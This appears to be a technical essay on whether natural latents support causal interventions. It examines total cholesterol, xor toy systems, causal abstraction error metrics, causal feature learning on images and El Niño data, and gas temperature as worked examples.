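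S1 meets both requirements, to within its small error. The sign of the first mean predicts the second batch nearly as well as all 400 readings do. The sign is also enough for planning, because overwriting the first batch in any way has no effect on the second. The two equations never compare a prediction with the result of an intervention, so both can hold even when the chance is 0.99994 for the prediction and 0.5 after the intervention. Wentworth's condition for planning is the first of the three tests, and it doesn't imply the second.

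The later definition of a natural latent keeps only the condition for prediction. If Λ = f1(X1), then mediation between two parts is the same as P(X2 | f1(X1)) = P(X2 | X1), the first equation above. Redundancy also requires X2 to determine Λ, and neither condition contains a do().

Wentworth and Lorell also use prediction to explain why different minds might converge on natural latents. They expect a system that must predict some observations from others, and can pass only limited information between them, to tend to represent the natural latent. A system that predicts the second batch from the first would tend to store one bit. That bit could represent T or S1, and the predictions would be almost equally good either way. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) argues that abstractions built without causal structure can be uninformative or even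 misleading, and tries to build that structure into this kind of compression.

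## Total cholesterol: one value that can be set in many ways

Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the choice of total cholesterol as the variable.

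Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). The consensus they cite is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet can raise the total through either one. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the risk score be LDL minus HDL:

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 70 |
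| Diet that raises LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Diet that raises HDL | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 |

Both new diets set total cholesterol to 200, but one raises the risk score by 30 and the other lowers it by 30. The effect of setting the total to 200 is therefore undefined until someone specifies the method. Causal researchers call this an ambiguous manipulation. Total cholesterol fails the first test because different ways of setting it to the same value have different effects.

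Whether a variable has this defect depends on the outcome. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post that explains Rubenstein and colleagues' theory, points out that total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. LDL also summarizes many possible arrangements of atoms, but it still works as a variable for heart disease because all the arrangements with the same LDL level affect the heart in the same way.

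### Total cholesterol is not natural over two blood samples

Suppose a nurse takes two blood samples from a patient a few minutes apart. The LDL and HDL levels in each sample, rounded so that the samples agree, form one part of the system. Either sample is enough to determine total cholesterol, so redundancy holds.

Mediation fails, however. Suppose that half the patients with a total of 200 have the 150–50 split and half have the 120–80 split. Someone who knows only the total can't predict which split the second sample will show, but someone who also sees the first sample can. Among these patients, the samples still share one bit of information once the total is known, so the mediation error is 1 bit.

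The natural latent is the pair (LDL, HDL). Each sample reveals the pair, and once the pair is known, neither sample gives any more information about the other. Rubenstein and colleagues say we need to consider these same two variables separately when reasoning about heart disease.

Naturality limits the ambiguity in setting a latent. Suppose the parts affect an outcome only through some quantity D, and D can be determined from any one part alone. By the theorem behind uniqueness, a natural latent Λ then determines D. So if two settings of the parts both occur in the undisturbed system and have the same Λ, they also have the same D and the same effect on the outcome. An exact natural latent can be ambiguous to set only if the outcome depends on a detail that at least one part lacks, or if the intervention creates a combination of parts that never occurs naturally.

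The guarantee is weaker for approximate natural latents, because the theorem then limits the uncertainty about D only on average over the undisturbed distribution. An intervention can make a rare combination common, and the uncertainty about D may then be much larger than that average.

The guarantee also depends on what the parts record. If a laboratory reports only the total for each sample, each part is a single number, and total cholesterol is an exact natural latent over the two reports. But the two diets still have opposite effects. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which researchers measured LDL and HDL only through their sum.

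### A natural latent with the same defect

Even when the parts record everything, a natural latent leaves out their private details. The shared-bit system, with X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B), shows what can go wrong. Add an outcome Y outside the system that depends on X1:

Y = S xor A

Xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Nothing about X1 and X2 has changed, so S is still an exact natural latent over them.

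If S is only a summary of the parts, someone who wants to set it to 1 has to write a 1 into both copies and also choose values for A and B. B doesn't matter for Y, but A does:

| | A set to 0 | A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S set to 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| S set to 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

Setting S to 1 therefore gives Y = 1 or Y = 0, depending on how it is done. The problem was milder in the earlier example of an alarm that rings whenever A = 1, because S had no influence on the alarm. Here, changing S while holding A fixed always changes Y.

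Observational data on S and Y don't show this. A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Y is 1 half the time whether S is 0 or 1. Someone who looked only for correlations would conclude that S and Y are unrelated.

The ambiguity disappears if S is a physical bit that has its own equation and that both parts copy. Setting this bit to 1 leaves A as a fair coin flip, so Y is 1 half the time, the same as when we condition on S = 1.

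### Counting the outcome as a part

The problem appears if we treat Y as a third part, because mediation then requires X1, X2 and Y to be independent given S. But if S = 1 and A = 0 in X1, then Y must be 1. X1 gives one bit of information about Y beyond what S gives, and the mediation error rises from 0 to 1 bit.

Redundancy also fails, because Y alone gives no information about S. That failure is less informative, since it would also occur if Y were an unrelated coin flip that no setting of X1 could affect. The mediation error would then be zero.

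No other latent is natural over the three parts either. X2 and Y are independent, so only a constant can be determined from each of them separately, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation between X1 and X2.

Checking whether S mediates between X1 and Y is therefore a useful test for ambiguity. If it does, P(Y | X1) depends on X1 only through S. If there is also no hidden cause affecting both X1 and Y, setting X1 to a value gives the same distribution of Y as observing that value, so every setting of X1 with the same copy of S has the same effect on Y.

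This test has two practical limits. First, we have to know which outcomes we care about and have data on them, whereas a natural latent was appealing because we could find it from the parts alone. Second, the parts must contain the detail that the total leaves out. If the laboratory reports give only total cholesterol, adding heart disease as a third part doesn't reveal the problem. The reports are constant once the total is known, so they carry no further information about heart disease, and mediation holds exactly even though the two diets have opposite effects.

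### Measuring how ambiguous an intervention is

One reply is that a coarse variable can be useful without being perfect. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) extended the theory of causal abstraction to coarse models that only approximate the detailed system. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), they also applied this idea to probabilistic models, which allows for uncertainty in the abstraction.

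To use an approximation, we need to know how large its errors are. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give a general formula. Let ν be an intervention on the coarse model, such as setting the total to 200, and let μ be one of the micro-interventions that carry it out. The consistency error is

E(ν, μ) = D(coarse outcome under do(ν), summarised detailed outcome under do(μ))

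where D is some measure of distance. Each micro-intervention has its own error, so someone must decide how to combine them. Some researchers take the worst case, while others take an average weighted by how likely each micro-intervention is.

Suppose nine in ten diets that bring total cholesterol to 200 produce the 150–50 split, and one in ten produces the 120–80 split. The average risk score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. A coarse model that predicts 94 is off by 6 for the common split and by 54 for the rare one, for an average error of 10.8. A model that predicts 70 has a smaller worst-case error, 30, but its average error is also 30. The model that predicts 94 is better for someone who will use the usual mix of diets, but its prediction would be far too high for someone who deliberately chose a diet that raises HDL.

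We should also average the errors rather than the outcomes. In the xor example, suppose the coarse model predicts that Y is a fair coin flip whatever the value of S. Every micro-intervention makes Y certain, so the predicted probability that Y = 1 is always off by 1/2, and the average error is 1/2. But if we first average the outcomes over equally likely values of A, Y is 1 half the time, as predicted, and the error appears to be zero even though the prediction is no better than a guess for any particular action.

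### Which measures detect a bad abstraction

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with a generally accepted coarse explanation. The systems included a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits and an old computer processor, the MOS 6502. They also constructed invalid explanations for each system. A good measure should give the accepted explanation a low error and the invalid ones a high error.

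Only the causal measures separated the two reliably. Measures based on matching observations, reproducing responses to inputs or preserving information all missed some failures. We should expect this if the information in a latent doesn't determine its effects.

They also designed six small failures that are invisible in ordinary observations or appear only under particular interventions. One is very similar to the xor example. The coarse model is a chain, X → M → Y, and it omits two bits, a and b, as irrelevant. In the valid detailed system, Y equals M. In the invalid one, Y = M or (a xor b), so Y can be 1 even if M is 0. Measures that used interventions only on X, M and Y consistently missed this failure, while those that also used interventions on a and b detected it as the number of sampled interventions grew.

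Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, includes this check on omitted variables, which they call a faithfulness test. It averages the consistency error over coarse interventions, the micro-interventions that carry them out, and the noise in the system. It was the only kind of measure that detected all six failures.

Another of the six involves states that never occur naturally. M can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the undisturbed system produces only 0 and 2. In the valid coarse model, Y depends on whether M is at least 2, and in the invalid one, it depends on whether M is at least 1. Their predictions differ only when M = 1, so passive observation cannot distinguish them, but a single intervention that sets M to 1 can. A natural latent learned from the undisturbed system could be wrong in the same way about combinations of values that were never observed.

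For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. Méloux and colleagues show that if an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the number of interventions needed to detect the error grows in proportion to 1/p. To have a 95% chance of encountering a cholesterol split that one diet in ten produces, we would have to sample 29 diets. For a split that one diet in a hundred produces, we would need about 300.

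The support for the faithfulness test is narrower than the headline result suggests. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and a gene network, had any omitted variables to disturb. All the coarse models were also deterministic. Every measure of this kind requires intervening on the detailed system, or at least simulating it, so someone who has only observed X1 and X2 can't calculate the error for Y.

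### Defining the intervention as a random choice

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* takes a different approach, which removes the ambiguity by definition. Setting a coarse variable to a value means choosing at random among the detailed settings with that value, with the probabilities they have in the undisturbed system. If X has no causes within the model, this gives

P(Y | do(Λ = λ)) = Σ P(X = x | Λ = λ) P(Y | do(X = x))

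where the sum runs over the detailed settings x whose coarse value is λ. Wentworth proposed a similar remedy for his medical sensor. The new theory adds a full account of how the coarse causal model must change as a result.

The paper illustrates this with insurance. Two companies offer two cheap plans and one expensive plan. One cheap plan leads to approval of a claim 90% of the time, and the other 10%. When the first company offers a cheap plan, it offers the one with 90% approval 80% of the time, while the second company does so 20% of the time. A data scientist wants to merge the two cheap plans and ask what happens if a customer gets "a cheap plan".

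Under the definition, the answer depends on the company. With the first company, the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the second, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the companies are equally common, as the example specifies, the overall chance is 0.5. (The paper's own total of 0.596 instead weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3.)

This changes the causal diagram. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so fixing the plan makes the company irrelevant to approval. Fixing only that the plan is cheap does not, because the company still influences which cheap plan the customer gets. The coarse diagram therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval. The missing detail becomes part of the noise in the coarse model, and the paper calls the result a *projected abstraction*. Given the full detailed model, the paper's algorithm builds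 a coarse model that gives the same answer to every coarse question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

The argument for this approach is practical. Any summary that reduces the amount of data loses information, and we rarely know the detailed model well enough to check that the loss is harmless. If we required the abstract invariance condition, we would have to give up many useful summaries.

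But the definition can make a latent look better than it is. If no hidden cause affects both X and Y, then P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x), and the sum in the formula is P(Y | Λ = λ). The latent then automatically passes the second test, that intervening has the effect conditioning predicts.

If the two cholesterol splits are equally common, the definition assigns an average risk score of 70 to a total of 200. That is correct for an imaginary treatment that gives each patient one of the two splits at random, but neither diet does this. In the xor example, the definition implies that S has no effect on Y, although anyone who can hold A fixed can control Y completely by changing S. The paper acknowledges that other probabilities are possible. Predicting the effect of a real action requires the probabilities with which that action produces each detailed setting.

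### Keeping the details that matter

The remaining option is to choose a summary that keeps every detail that affects the outcome. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) explain in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* why this is hard to do from data alone. Without knowledge of the mechanism, the only summary guaranteed to satisfy the abstract invariance condition is one that merges no values.

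In one example, two of three pictures show the same animal at different angles. Merging those two is safe if the outcome depends on whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but not if it depends on whether the animal is lying on its side.

Their solution is to use known invariances, which are changes to the cause that never alter its direct effects, such as rotating the picture when only the species matters. If we merge any two values connected by a chain of such changes, the resulting summary is guaranteed to satisfy the condition. Given the known invariances, no coarser summary has this guarantee. Any finer summary also satisfies the condition, so if we miss an invariance, the summary is less simple but still correct.

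For instance, in an election where three districts each vote for one of two candidates, the order of the districts doesn't affect who wins, so the eight possible combinations of votes reduce to four possible totals.

Kroeger and colleagues use contrastive learning to find such summaries, training a neural network to represent an input and its transformed versions similarly and different inputs differently. In a simulated election with two provinces, they estimated the chance that a candidate would win if every district in one province voted for that candidate. Their method had much lower error than an earlier one that tried to preserve all the details. The earlier method did not reliably beat the naive approach of treating the conditional probability as the effect of an intervention. Their method also estimated the effect of a pneumonia treatment more accurately, using about 6,000 chest X-rays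 and assuming that changes such as shifting or blurring an image didn't matter.

In the shared-bit system, we can safely merge (1, 0) with (1, 1) and keep only S if we know that flipping A leaves the outcome unchanged. Mediation and redundancy over X1 and X2 don't establish that it does.

When Y = S xor A, flipping A alone always changes Y, but flipping S and A together never does. We can therefore merge the X1 settings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also merge (0, 1) and (1, 0). The coarsest safe summary of X1 is S xor A, which is statistically independent of the natural latent S.

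## Images and El Niño: when statistical classes match causal classes

Experiments can show which details do not affect a mechanism, and observational data can reduce the number of experiments needed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed this approach for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). A picture has thousands of pixels, but a person or a neuron may respond to only a few features of it. Causal feature learning is meant to find those features without starting from a list of candidates.

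### Grouping images by prediction and by effect

Let I be an image and T a behaviour that occurs (T = 1) or does not (T = 0). The *observational partition* puts two images in the same class if seeing either one gives the same probability of the behaviour. The *causal partition* puts them in the same class if showing either one has the same effect on that probability. Showing image i, written do(I = i), means replacing the pixels and leaving everything else alone, including whatever produced the original picture.

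The two partitions can differ if a hidden variable H influences both the picture and the behaviour:

P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | do(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h)

Both sums run over the values h of the hidden variable H. Someone who sees a picture learns something about H from it, but swapping in a new picture leaves H with its usual distribution.

In the paper's main example, two hidden fair coins, H1 and H2, determine what the picture contains. If H1 = 1, it has at least one vertical bar, and if H2 = 1, it has at least one horizontal bar. The behaviour is more likely if the picture has a horizontal bar, and also more likely if H1 = 1. To put invented numbers on this, let the probability of the behaviour be 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if H1 = 1:

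| Bars in the picture | Chance of the behaviour if we see the picture | Chance if we show the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A vertical bar in an unaltered picture indicates that H1 = 1, which makes the behaviour more likely. Painting a vertical bar onto the picture doesn't change H1, so it doesn't affect the behaviour. The pictures fall into four observational classes but only two causal ones.

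### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, the causal partition merges observational classes but never splits one. We should normally expect this, by the Causal Coarsening Theorem. The theorem assumes that every variable has finitely many values and that the image can influence the behaviour but not the reverse, though hidden variables may influence both. Under these assumptions, the set of distributions in which two images give the same prediction of the behaviour but have different effects on it has measure zero.

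The proof goes as follows:

1. Three sets of probabilities describe the system: P(T | i, h), P(i | h) and P(h). Hold the first and third fixed. This fixes the effect of every image, by the second formula above.
2. Take two images, i and j, with different effects. Requiring them to have equal predictions gives a polynomial equation in the remaining probabilities, P(i | h) and P(j | h).
3. This equation can fail. Since the effects differ, there must be some hidden state in which the behaviour responds differently to i and j. If both images occur only in that state, their predictions differ too.
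4. A polynomial equation that fails somewhere can hold only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero. Integrating over the probabilities held fixed in step 1 extends this to the whole family of systems.

Exceptions exist. Suppose that a horizontal bar and H1 = 1 each add 0.4 to the probability of the behaviour. Pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar then both predict the behaviour with probability 0.5, so they share an observational class. But showing the first kind gives a probability of 0.3 and showing the second gives 0.7, so they belong to different causal classes. Chalupka and colleagues say the vertical bar is as strongly correlated with the behaviour as the horizontal one. With fair coins, this exception would arise whenever those correlations were exactly equal.

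Nearly equal predictions are a bigger practical problem because they do not have measure zero. If the two predictions were 0.49 and 0.51, the pictures would correctly be in different classes under the theorem. But someone with a few hundred observations would probably put them in the same class, even though the effects of showing them would still be about 0.3 and 0.7.

The original theorem also included the stronger claim that its conclusion holds for almost all distributions with any *given* observational partition. A reviewer later found an error in the theorem. The bars example shows why the stronger claim can't be right. If we consider only systems in which "vertical only" and "horizontal only" have equal predictions, we can't dismiss that equality as a coincidence. Nothing makes the effects equal as well, so almost every such system is an exception to the theorem's conclusion.

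*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) gives the corrected version, which dates from 2017. It holds fixed the causal partition and a "confounding partition", which groups images that are equally likely in every hidden state. Among the distributions with those two partitions, the exceptions have measure zero, so if a mechanism responds differently to two images, the predictions made from them will almost never be exactly equal. The paper extends the result to continuous outcomes by sorting them into bins.

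### What this implies for a natural latent

We can get a natural latent from the bars by adding a second picture. The same two coins determine which kinds of bar it contains, but its bar positions and background noise are chosen independently. The person whose behaviour we are studying sees only the first picture. The two pictures are independent given the coins, and each shows how both coins landed, so the natural latent is a pair of bits that records which kinds of bar are present.

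This latent also screens off the behaviour, meaning that once we know which kinds of bar are present, nothing else in the pictures helps to predict T. All versions of the first picture with the same latent value therefore belong to the same observational class. If the causal partition only merges observational classes, these versions also have the same effect, and the latent passes the first of the three tests.

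The previous section reached the same conclusion by assuming that no hidden cause affects both the parts and the outcome. Here we can allow such hidden causes, but we have to assume that equal predictions don't result from an exact cancellation. Chalupka and colleagues note that this assumption is closely connected to faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference. Faithfulness means, roughly, that independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a coincidental cancellation.

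A natural latent that meets this condition is fine enough to predict effects, but it may be finer than necessary. The latent in the example has four values, but the first picture has only two different effects, because the vertical-bar bit makes no difference to the behaviour. Setting the hidden cause directly, with H1 = 1, does change the behaviour as well as the bars. The sensor example had the same difference between changing a hidden cause and changing the record of it.

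The second test can fail even when the statistical and causal partitions match. An appendix to the 2014 paper gives an example in which the image is either all black or all white, and a hidden variable affects both the image and the behaviour. Both partitions put black and white in separate classes. But the effect of showing a black image on the behaviour generally differs from what we would predict after merely seeing one, because an image is evidence about the hidden variable only if we did not choose it.

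### When some combinations are impossible

Exact redundancy rules out some combinations of the parts. A combination that never occurs has no observational class, so the theorem doesn't cover its effects. For example, an alarm that rings when the two pictures have different bars is always silent in the undisturbed system, where the bars always match. Repainting one picture can set it off, but we couldn't learn this from any grouping of the pairs that naturally occur.

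The combinations that do occur raise the same problem as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The original proof lets the probabilities P(i | h) vary over their full range. Systems in which some of these probabilities must be zero have measure zero, so the result could fail for all such systems. The bars example is one of them, since a vertical bar never appears when H1 = 0. The proofs by Chalupka and colleagues do not address this case, and no other published proof seems to.

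For combinations that do occur, a different argument works:

1. Fix the joint distribution of the parts and the hidden variable, including its zeros. Also fix the effect of each causal class. Only the probabilities P(T = 1 | x, h) can still vary, where x is a setting of the parts.
2. Take two settings from different causal classes, with effects c and c'. Requiring equal predictions gives a linear equation in the probabilities that can still vary.
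3. This equation fails if T ignores the hidden variable, because the predictions are then c and c', which are different.
4. The allowed values form a convex set, and a linear equation that fails somewhere in a convex set can hold only on a measure-zero part of it.

So the zeros cause no problem here, as long as the mechanism producing T could have had any probabilities consistent with the causal partition. People often build mechanisms for which this is a bad assumption. Suppose the private bit A in the shared-bit system copies a hidden bit H, and a tamper alarm rings only if A = 1 and H = 0. In the undisturbed system, A always equals H, so the alarm never rings. Every setting of X1 then gives the same prediction, and S trivially screens off the alarm. But setting X1 to (1, 1) sets off the alarm half the time, while setting it to (1, 0) never does. This system is a measure-zero exception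 but not an unlikely one, because tamper alarms are supposed to stay silent until someone interferes.

### One experiment per class

If we accept the theorem's conclusion, we don't have to test every image. Chalupka and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Use observational data to sort the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class and measure the effect of showing it.
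3. Give every other image in the class the same effect, and merge classes whose effects match.

There are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, but the bars example needs only four experiments, one for each class. The effects are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, so the four classes merge into two. If a natural latent screens off the outcome, we need at most one experiment per value of the latent.

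In the tamper alarm example, all settings of X1 are in one observational class, so the procedure calls for a single experiment. If we happen to test (1, 0), we will wrongly conclude that no setting of X1 can ring the alarm. Testing several members of each class would make this mistake less likely, but it would require more experiments.

Chalupka and colleagues tested their approach on simulated pictures with bars. They trained a neural network to predict the effects found by this procedure, then used it to search for small changes to a picture that would change the behaviour. At first, about 40% of the changes failed. The network's training pictures had correct causal labels, but they came from the observational data, and the search produced pictures unlike them. The researchers measured the true effects of the altered pictures, added the pictures and their effects to the training data, and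 repeated the process. After twenty rounds, only about 6% of the changes failed, and the network had learned to alter the horizontal bars and ignore the vertical ones.

We can also use the approach without choosing a behaviour in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) groups outcomes as well as images, putting two outcomes together if every image makes them equally likely. It simulates 100 neurons, some of which respond to bars. A horizontal bar causes a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar causes a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8, so all four combinations of bars have different effects. But someone who cares only about the pulse can ignore the vertical bars, so we can't tell which distinctions in a latent can be ignored until we know which outcomes matter.

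All of this work treats two images as having the same effect if they give the same outcome probabilities. Kroeger and colleagues point out that this is weaker than their version of the abstract invariance condition, which requires the same outcome for every value of the noise. For example, if T = A xor H and H is a hidden fair coin, T is 1 half the time whether we set A to 0 or 1. Causal feature learning would merge the two settings, although switching between them changes T for any fixed H.

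### El Niño

Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues first applied the method to real data in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016). Winds near the equator usually push surface water west across the Pacific, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño, this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. During La Niña, the opposite phase, more cold water rises and the eastern Pacific becomes colder than usual.

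The El Niño data consist of 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each pair has one map of the west-to-east wind near the surface and one of the sea surface temperature, both averaged over the same week. The maps come from a climate model fitted to measurements, so some values are estimates for places and times without observations.

The algorithm had no information about when past El Niños occurred. A neural network first learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm grouped wind maps with similar predictions. It then grouped temperature maps according to how common similar maps were under each class of wind. Chalupka and colleagues asked for four classes of each kind and named them afterward. The rows below give the approximate chance of each temperature class:

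| Wind class | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The names El Niño and La Niña fit these classes well. El Niño is usually defined by temperatures more than 0.5°C above normal in one region of the Pacific. About three-quarters of the maps in the El Niño class meet that threshold, and about 85% of those in the La Niña class are at least as far below normal. Ordinary clustering, which ignores the relation between wind and temperature, did worse with four classes and did not surpass the new method even with up to 16.

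As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the maps in time, so that the winds were no longer related to the temperatures. The four wind classes then gave almost identical predictions, so they were effectively one class. None of the temperature classes matched El Niño or La Niña. The original result must therefore depend on how wind and temperature vary together.

However, El Niño is not a natural latent over the wind and temperature maps. The wind class approximately mediates between them, since it is meant to keep all the information in the wind map about temperature. But redundancy fails, because a warm temperature map is compatible with three of the four wind classes.

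The study also can't establish that the wind classes are causal. Winds change the sea's temperature, but the temperature also changes the winds through air pressure, and the theorem doesn't cover feedback. Even without feedback, some distinctions between wind classes might have no effect on temperature. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but their claim that two wind maps in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature class is too strong. Their algorithm groups maps whose average predictions are similar, while the theorem requires the whole predicted distributions to be identical, so near misses like the one with the bars remain possible.

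Because nobody can rearrange the winds over the Pacific, Chalupka and colleagues suggest running the experiment in a detailed climate model, switching the winds from one class to another and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely.

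## The temperature of a gas: when intervention on a natural latent works

The temperature of a gas is a standard example of a natural latent, and it is easy to change. People can heat a gas and predict its pressure an hour later from the new temperature, without knowing where any of the molecules are. This makes temperature a good candidate for a natural latent that supports intervention.

### Two ways to divide a gas into parts

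Suppose a gas is at equilibrium in a sealed, insulated container of fixed size, and we don't know its temperature. We can divide the gas into small, well-separated chunks and let each part be the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk.

A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, and their average energy of motion gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. If we round to the nearest thousandth of a degree, the temperatures from two such chunks differ only about once in 600 tries, so redundancy holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell expect mediation to hold approximately too, because the molecules' chaotic motion scrambles everything distant chunks might have in common apart from the temperature.

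We can also divide the gas by time. Let X1 be the state of the whole gas now and X2 its state an hour later. The container is insulated, so the energy stays constant and can be calculated from either state. In a container of fixed size, the energy determines the temperature. After an hour of collisions, practically nothing else about X1 helps to predict X2.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern using a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and on chance. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some number of steps while the rest mixes thoroughly, that component is an approximate natural latent over the initial and final states.

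For example, let the state consist of two bits, K and M, which both start as fair coin flips. At each step, K flips with probability 1/10,000 and M flips with probability 1/10. If we take the initial value of K as the latent, the errors in bits are:

| Steps between X1 and X2 | Mediation error | Entropy of K left after seeing X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | less than 0.000000001 | 0.045 |
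| 50,000 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

After one step, X2 still depends heavily on the initial value of M. After 50,000 steps, we can no longer infer the initial value of K from X2. K is a good natural latent only in between. Similarly, the temperature of a gas is a good natural latent only after collisions have scrambled its molecules and before its heat leaks through the insulation.

A mixing chain approaches the same long-run distribution from any starting distribution. *Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes* proves this, including for a chain that starts in one particular state. Setting M to 1 chooses the starting state, so the result covers this intervention. Fifty steps later, M is a fair coin flip again, whether or not someone set its initial value.

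### Why an earlier part can be set

We can prove that intervention works for two times under the following assumptions:

1. X1 comes before X2, so X2 can't affect it.
2. No confounder affects both X1 and X2.
3. The setting x1 sometimes occurs in the undisturbed system.
4. X1 determines the latent exactly, so Λ = f1(X1).
5. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ.

Then

P(X2 | do(X1 = x1)) = P(X2 | X1 = x1) = P(X2 | Λ = f1(x1))

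The first equality follows from assumptions 1 to 3, because X1 and X2 can then be correlated only through X1's effect on X2. The second follows from assumptions 4 and 5, because we can infer Λ from x1, and the other details of x1 don't help to predict X2.

The last expression depends on x1 only through f1(x1). So all settings of X1 within its normal range that give the latent the same value have the same effect on X2, and conditioning predicts that effect correctly. The first two tests therefore pass. If X2 also determines Λ exactly, the third test passes because f2(X2) always equals the chosen value.

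The earlier test for ambiguity used the same reasoning, but we had to check separately that the latent mediated between X1 and the outcome. Here the outcome is X2, so mediation is already part of the definition of a natural latent. The proof doesn't cover other outcomes, such as an alarm that responds to a private detail of X1.

If mediation holds only approximately, the prediction can be wrong for some settings. If we measure the error for each setting by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weight the settings by how often they naturally occur, the average error equals the mediation error. With a mediation error of 0.001 bits, the predicted probability of any event is off by at most about 0.02 on average. But a setting that occurs one time in a million could have a divergence of up to 1,000 bits without pushing the average above 0.001 bits, so the average puts almost no limit on the error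 for rare settings.

The insulated container rules out a confounder. Suppose instead that the gas is in a thin glass bottle, in a room that a thermostat keeps at a constant but unknown temperature. The temperature is still a natural latent over the gas at noon and the gas at one o'clock. But if we heat the bottle to 40°C at noon and the thermostat is set to 20°C, the gas will have cooled to about 20°C by one o'clock. The thermostat affects the gas at both times, so a lasting change requires changing the thermostat's setting.

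### Heating one chunk

Chunks of gas at the same moment don't meet the assumptions. None of them comes before the others, and the earlier state of the gas is a confounder because it affects them all.

Suppose an insulated container of gas has two equal halves at 300 K (about 27°C), and we quickly heat the left half to 320 K. The right half is still at 300 K, so the two halves now give different values for the temperature of the gas. Heat then flows from left to right until both halves reach 310 K, which is not the value we set. If we divided the gas into a hundred equal chunks instead, heating one of them by 20 degrees would eventually warm the whole gas by only 0.2 degrees.

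Unlike two files copied from a common source, the chunks of gas return to a common temperature, because their molecules collide. We can bring every chunk to 320 K by adding enough energy to heat the whole gas, at any location, and waiting for it to spread. This is an intervention on the whole gas at an earlier time, and the later chunks are pieces of X2.

However, a gas with one hot corner is outside the normal range of a gas that is always at equilibrium, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. We also need to know that heat spreads out from unusual starting states, which is true of gases but doesn't follow from temperature being a natural latent.

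### Settings outside the normal range

Suppose we heat the left half to 350 K and cool the right half to 250 K. The average is still 300 K, and an hour later the whole gas will be at 300 K. But a bar of chocolate in the left half may melt before then, while one in the right half stays solid. The average temperature is enough to predict the final state of the gas, but not what happens along the way.

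A commenter on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, considers almost the same case, freezing half a room and burning the other half. The commenter argues that temperature doesn't need to behave well under such an intervention, and recommends weighting interventions by how likely they are. As with the diets, the right weights depend on who is intervening and with what equipment.

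Compression causes a different problem, because it changes temperature and volume together. Suppose we have helium at 300 K in an insulated cylinder and push in a piston until the volume halves. The temperature rises to about 476 K and the pressure to about 3.2 times its original value. If we heat the helium to 476 K without moving the piston, the pressure rises to about 1.6 times the original. "Setting the temperature to 476 K" therefore has no single effect on pressure.

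The original natural latent left out the volume because the container never changed size. If the volume varies, separated chunks share a density as well as a temperature, and the natural latent has to include both. Temperature and density together determine the pressure. But someone who had only seen the gas in a fixed container would have had no reason to include density, and would not know what to expect when a piston changed the volume.

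### Reversing every molecule's velocity

The two-time result assumes that the gas loses almost all trace of its earlier details, but under Newton's laws a perfectly isolated gas never loses any. Given the exact position and velocity of every molecule at one time, we could in principle calculate them at any earlier or later time. X1 and X2 would then determine each other, and the only natural latent over them would be the complete state of the gas.

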